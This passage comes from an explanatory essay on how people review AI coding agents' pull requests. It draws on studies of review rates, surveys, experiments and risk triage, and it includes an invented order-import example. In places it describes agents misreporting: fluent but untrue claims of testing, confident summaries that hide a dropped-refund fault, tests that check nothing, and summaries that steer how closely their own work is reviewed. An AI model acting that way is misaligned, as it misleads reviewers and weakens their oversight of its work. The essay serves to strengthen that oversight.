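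Google similarly recommends the simplest model of release risk that meets the team's needs, because in its experience, trying to make the model as technically correct as possible often leads to too much work on it. The reviewer can also avoid overstating the result by reporting the count, "no failures in 598 refunds from three days in March", and letting readers judge how far it applies to the refunds they expect.

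## How much of this checking do reviewers do, and how should limited time be spent?

The checks described so far could take an hour or more, even on a change as small as the order import. Records from real projects suggest that most agent pull requests get much less attention than that.

### What pull request records show

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects. The pull requests came from the AIDev dataset, so the agents date from 2025. No review was recorded for 61.38% of them. Of the 12,975 with a review, 58.77% were reviewed only by AI agents, 10.14% only by people, and 31.09% by both. People therefore have a recorded review on only about 16% of all the pull requests.

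Duma and colleagues point out that a maintainer can inspect a change without leaving a comment, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked. They also counted an approval without a comment as no review. But their count of human comments includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which don't show that anyone read the code.

They then compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects.

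| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had a recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Had any visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed by people alone (share of those reviewed) | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Human comments that instruct an AI agent | 25.92% | 1.63% |

People took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the code. The project seems to matter more than the author, because about 74% of agent pull requests in the popular projects outside this comparison had no recorded review. The kind of participation did differ by author. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work told an agent to do something, such as fix a failed check. Someone who writes such a comment may have studied the code or only seen that the check failed. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or complexity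 of the changes.

Measured review rates are much higher when silent approvals count as reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI and counted any formal review by a person other than the author. The rate was about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use and typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

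*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of exchange when people reviewed AI-generated code than when they reviewed human-written code. This is weak evidence of closer scrutiny. Reviews of human-written code averaged only 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about a fifth of a round, and some of the extra rounds came from AI agents continuing the conversation.

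Agents' pull requests also merge faster on average than people's, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), although those from four of the five agents it studied attract more comments. The paper suggests that agents' changes may be narrower and so easier to assess. *On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at pull requests that people made with AI help and found that most closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work.

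### One company's reviews over two years

The most detailed evidence comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

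The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

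Together, the shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests with a human review more than doubled, while the number without one rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but their approvals without comments roughly doubled. We would expect this if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful review and just clicked "approve" on the rest.

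The company's reviewers didn't neglect AI-authored changes more than other changes. He et al. compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

The share of pull requests that revert an earlier change declined slightly, even though less human review might be expected to let more faults through. Developers opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

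He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they are right not to claim more. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. If the company in the invented example merged the order import, refunds would disappear without an error, and the revert rate would not change until a customer complained. The revert rate also misses code that works but is hard to maintain. People may also have used AI for the safer changes, which would keep reverts low even with little review.

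The company is also unusual in that it set no limit on spending on AI tools and its leadership promoted them. Other firms may therefore see smaller gains in output and less pressure on reviewers.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe themselves as stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 practitioners the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests.

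| Answer | For human-authored changes | For AI-authored changes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually approves after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Usually approves once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks approval if a part remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves and documents the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The last two rows are answers to a question about a part of the change that is probably correct but that the reviewer doesn't have time to verify.

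Respondents were less willing to accept tests as sufficient evidence for AI-authored changes, but more of them said they would run or inspect the tests (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human-authored changes). Rahman and colleagues explain that a test can help someone investigate a change without being a good enough reason to approve it. For AI-authored changes, respondents also ranked running the code higher among the activities that take up their review time, and reading the description lower.

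This is close to what reviewers should do, given the evidence on summaries and tests, but it is harder to find in the records. At one company, 21% of pull requests had a human comment, which is fewer than one might expect if 55% of reviewers reason through every critical case of an AI-authored change. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, people took part in reviews of agents' work no more often than in reviews of people's work, though one might expect them to do so more often.

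The survey and the records can still both be accurate. Survey respondents described what they do when they review a change, while the records include changes that nobody chose to review. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may also approve without commenting. But people tend to describe their habits favourably, and matching questions about human and AI work may have encouraged respondents to give different answers. Some survey invitations went to reviewers from AIDev projects, so a study could compare what the same people say and do, but Rahman and colleagues did not make that comparison.

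### What the experiments add

An experiment can separate the effect of an AI label from the effect of the code itself. In Singh's experiment with 385 developers, described earlier, the label had no statistically supported effect, but complex code led to more wrong approvals. Rahman and colleagues also summarise two smaller experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: inspect and repair AI-generated code, with or without being told its origin | 28 students | Telling them increased some forms of checking and improved performance |
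| Huang and colleagues: review changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine | 37 students | Participants accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often |

(This Tang led a different study from the one about developers' objections to agents.)

The results on labels are mixed, perhaps because the tasks differed. Tang's students had to find and fix faults, whereas Singh's developers only accepted or rejected a revision. The machine in Huang's study was an automatic repair tool that predates today's language models. I give Singh's experiment the most weight because it is by far the largest and the closest to a real approval decision. It suggests that marking a pull request "written by AI" does little to prevent wrong approvals, and that complexity is the greater danger.

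None of these experiments varied the summary, so they don't show whether a confident description leads reviewers to miss a fault. There is some evidence about comments from an AI reviewer, which also guide human reviewers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI assistance found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity defects. The paper suggests that automated support may draw attention towards the easier problems. For example, a reviewer might spend their time on 12 small comments, none of which concern the early return that drops refunds.

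### Start with checks that cost no attention

A reviewer can run the whole test suite, the style checks and the build before reading anything. In Rahman and colleagues' second paper on the same survey, the most common condition for starting to review an AI-authored pull request was passing tests or continuous integration, which 66.5% of respondents said they required.

This order mainly saves time, because a reviewer can send back a change that fails to build without reading it. But an agent can keep working until these checks pass, so they filter out less than they would for a person who submits a first attempt. In the order import, the checks would pass and the refunds would still disappear. It therefore makes sense to treat a pass as permission to start the review, and to spend the time saved on questions that the tests don't cover.

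### Ask the submitter for evidence that is cheap to check

Someone who submits an agent's work can save minutes while adding an hour to the reviewer's work. Respondents described several ways of returning that work to the submitter. Many put off reviewing an AI-authored pull request if the description was vague or generic (64.9%), if behaviour had changed without tests (51.0%), or if the change was very large and not divided into parts (51.0%). When asked what rule they would add for their team, a third of those who gave a usable answer wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a trial run and a plan for undoing a database change.

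Some projects already have such rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, 118 of which had a policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI assistance, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. They also cite a study that linked such policies to fuller discussion during review, though projects that write policies may be more careful anyway.

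An agent can also write the evidence, and it will answer a form question such as "Did you test the edge cases?" with a fluent yes. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." The best requests are for things the reviewer can rerun or spot-check in a few minutes. In the invented order import example, the reviewer could ask for the replay script and a list of every record whose outcome changed. An accurate list would include the 58 refunds, and a reviewer who doubted the list could rerun the script.

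The reviewer can also ask the submitter to explain one difficult part without consulting the agent. If the submitter can't explain why the import skips a repeated order number, nobody has yet understood that line, and the reviewer knows where to start reading. This takes both people's time, and a newcomer may understand the change but explain it badly.

### Keep each change small

Singh's finding about complexity is the best experimental reason to ask for simple changes, though the experiment used single revisions and didn't test whether splitting a large pull request helps. Among survey respondents, 57.7% said change size influenced their initial trust in AI-authored work, and 45.0% said the same for human work.

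Agents may be making pull requests larger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which is still short enough to read closely.

Splitting a change also creates work. Each part needs a description, a test run and a reviewer's attention, and reviewers at that company were already handling twice as many pull requests as before. Reviewers can also miss a fault that involves two parts when they see each one separately. If the agent had submitted the retry on Monday and the duplicate check on Thursday, each would have looked reasonable, and Thursday's reviewer might not have known that the check was there because of the retries. It's best to divide a change into parts whose purposes a reviewer can judge separately, which dividing by number of lines doesn't ensure.

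### Read more closely where a mistake would cost more

Reviewers already adjust their standards to the type of change. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed continuous integration.

| Type of change | Likely to accept from a person | Likely to accept from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
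| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that claims to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex feature logic | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The question about AI always came second and asked about explanation from a human, so the gaps may overstate the effect of AI authorship. The order of the rows is more useful, and most of it seems sensible. The biggest drop is for restructuring, where the main claim, that behavior hasn't changed, is hard to verify by running a few tests.

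I would be more cautious than these respondents about added tests. A weak test does no immediate harm, but later reviewers will count it as evidence. If an agent adds tests that check nothing, the next "all tests pass" result will be weaker evidence than it appears.

A more serious weakness of classifying changes by risk is that someone has to do it before anyone has read the code. If the label comes from the title or summary, the agent is in effect choosing how closely its own work will be examined. The order import would arrive as a small bug fix with passing tests, and a busy team might approve it without comment. A rule based on what the diff touches would classify it as high risk, because the changed function writes to the order system, where a mistake can lose customers' money.

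Teams can write such rules in advance by listing sensitive folders, database tables and functions. A program can then use the list to assign the level of review, and a person can raise it. Some respondents also wanted changes to permissions or security to go automatically to the person responsible for that area. The list will miss indirect effects, such as when a harmless-looking helper function is part of the payment code. A team can partly correct for this by giving a few randomly chosen "low-risk" changes a full review each month. If reviewers find serious faults in these changes, the rules are too lenient.

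### Use an AI reviewer for a second search

An AI reviewer can examine every change and doesn't tire. The company in He and colleagues' study relied on this, and automated review reached about 84% of its pull requests. The study didn't measure what the AI reviewers found, so the flat revert rate doesn't show whether they caught many faults or few.

Of the 200 surveyed practitioners who reported a substantive change in how they review, only 9% said they now used AI to review or sort changes first, often so that people could concentrate on design and risk.

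A comment is useful only if somebody acts on it. Zhong and colleagues found that between 85.2% and 86.7% of review conversations started by an AI agent received no further contribution from the agent or a person. Some of those reviews may have found nothing that needed a reply. A team could check its own AI reviewer by recording how many of 50 past comments were correct, how many were important, and how many led to a change.

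An AI reviewer may also not be independent of the coding agent. If it sees the agent's summary first, it may accept that account of the task. Even a reviewer built on a different model can make the same mistake as the coding agent, as agents from different companies did in the missile interceptor experiment. It seems better to give the reviewer the original task and the diff, without the summary, and ask a specific question. For the order import, one good question is "Which records would the old code have saved that the new code skips?" A general request to review the change could produce comments about variable names instead.

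An AI reviewer finding no problems is weak evidence that a code change has none. A team that allows automatic approval should treat this result as it would a passing test of unknown quality.

### Work from the overview down

Tools could also help reviewers decide where to look. Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, worked with developers to design a workflow for this. In a first workshop, 17 practitioners listed 64 problems with reviewing AI-generated changes that span several files. They then voted on which groups of problems were dangerous, and trust received 12 of the 17 votes. One complaint was that an agent presents every part of a change with the same confidence, even though some parts are much more likely to be wrong.

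In the resulting workflow, the reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, then examines individual files, and finally reads particular pieces of code. The tool shows the risk for each file and line, and lets the reviewer move between these three levels.

The researchers showed an animated prototype to other practitioners and received 97 responses. They excluded 54 that they judged to be written by AI and analysed the remaining 43. Of these, 63% expected the design to reduce their overall effort and 52% expected it to make judging trust easier. Average ratings for the three levels ranged from 3.50 to 3.91 out of 5.

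These are expectations from people who had watched a demonstration, about a third of whom had also taken part in the workshops. The study was a collaboration with JetBrains, which sells programming tools. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues did not measure whether the workflow saves time or helps reviewers find more faults.

The risk display could also mislead reviewers. If the tool rates the two lines of the duplicate check as low risk, a reviewer who trusts the rating will skip the only lines that matter. Teams can work in the same order without the ratings, since the procedure for reading the diff also starts with the list of files and ends with individual conditions.

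### Half an hour on the order import

Suppose the reviewer of the invented order import has 30 minutes. One reasonable plan is as follows.

| Minutes | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Start all 412 tests on the final commit and leave them running |
| 2–6 | Read the task, write down the expected edits, and compare them with the changed files |
| 6–12 | Read the diff and mark every new condition |
| 12–20 | Search for other uses of `order_number` |
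| 20–26 | Compare the summary's claims with the log and the test results |
| 26–30 | Write the decision and the reason for it |

The search leads to the refund code, so after about 20 minutes the reviewer has a reason to reject the change. The full replay, the split by scenario and the calculation of failure thresholds can wait until the agent has corrected the check. Doing them earlier would mean measuring code that has to change anyway.

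If the search had found nothing, the reviewer would have had to decide whether half an hour was enough for code that handles customers' money. I don't think it would have been. The easiest next step would have been to ask the submitter for a list of the records whose outcomes changed.

### If nobody can read everything

The review load at the company that He and colleagues studied is less alarming in absolute terms than its growth rate. The volume of pull requests there grew twice as fast as the pool of reviewers, which seems to support the common objection that agents now write too much code for people to review carefully. But in April 2026, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each. If every developer also reviewed that many, each would review about two per working day, and half of all pull requests changed 61 lines or fewer.

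The company could probably have had someone look at every change if it had accepted somewhat lower output. Understanding each change would take much longer, and the largest could take whole days. The shortage of review time is real, but it exists partly because the company chose to set a target for merged pull requests and none for review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes need no human review, and keeping track of the code that nobody reads.

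The objection is much stronger for a single enormous change. Suppose an agent translates a program of 500,000 lines into another language in ten days. An engineer reading eight hours a day would have to read more than 100 lines a minute to keep up. Nobody can review code at that speed, and refusing every such project would give up something valuable.

A translation has an advantage over most changes because the old program shows what the new one should do. The engineer can run both on the same inputs, investigate every difference, and then release the new version in stages. They still need to read the comparison code and any tests the agent changed, because a mistake there could hide thousands of others. They should also read parts where a fault might not show up in the output, such as security checks.

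Reading a random sample of the rest helps, but a clean sample gives only limited assurance. If the engineer finds no serious fault in 60 randomly chosen files, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of files with a serious fault they would notice is about 5%. In a program of 2,000 files, that could still mean nearly 100 faulty files. However, finding several faults in the sample is enough to reject the translation.

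A new feature of the same size has no old program to compare against. The team therefore has to either divide the work into parts that people can understand or limit what the unread code can do, for example by denying it access to payments and customer data.

Even a translation that behaves correctly may leave the team with code that nobody understands. Rahman and colleagues call this "understanding and ownership debt", the risk that no one can later diagnose or modify a change because no one understood it when it merged. They proposed the idea to interpret their survey and did not measure how often this happens. A team that accepts a large translation based on its behaviour should therefore set aside time afterwards to learn the code, starting with the parts most likely to need urgent repair.
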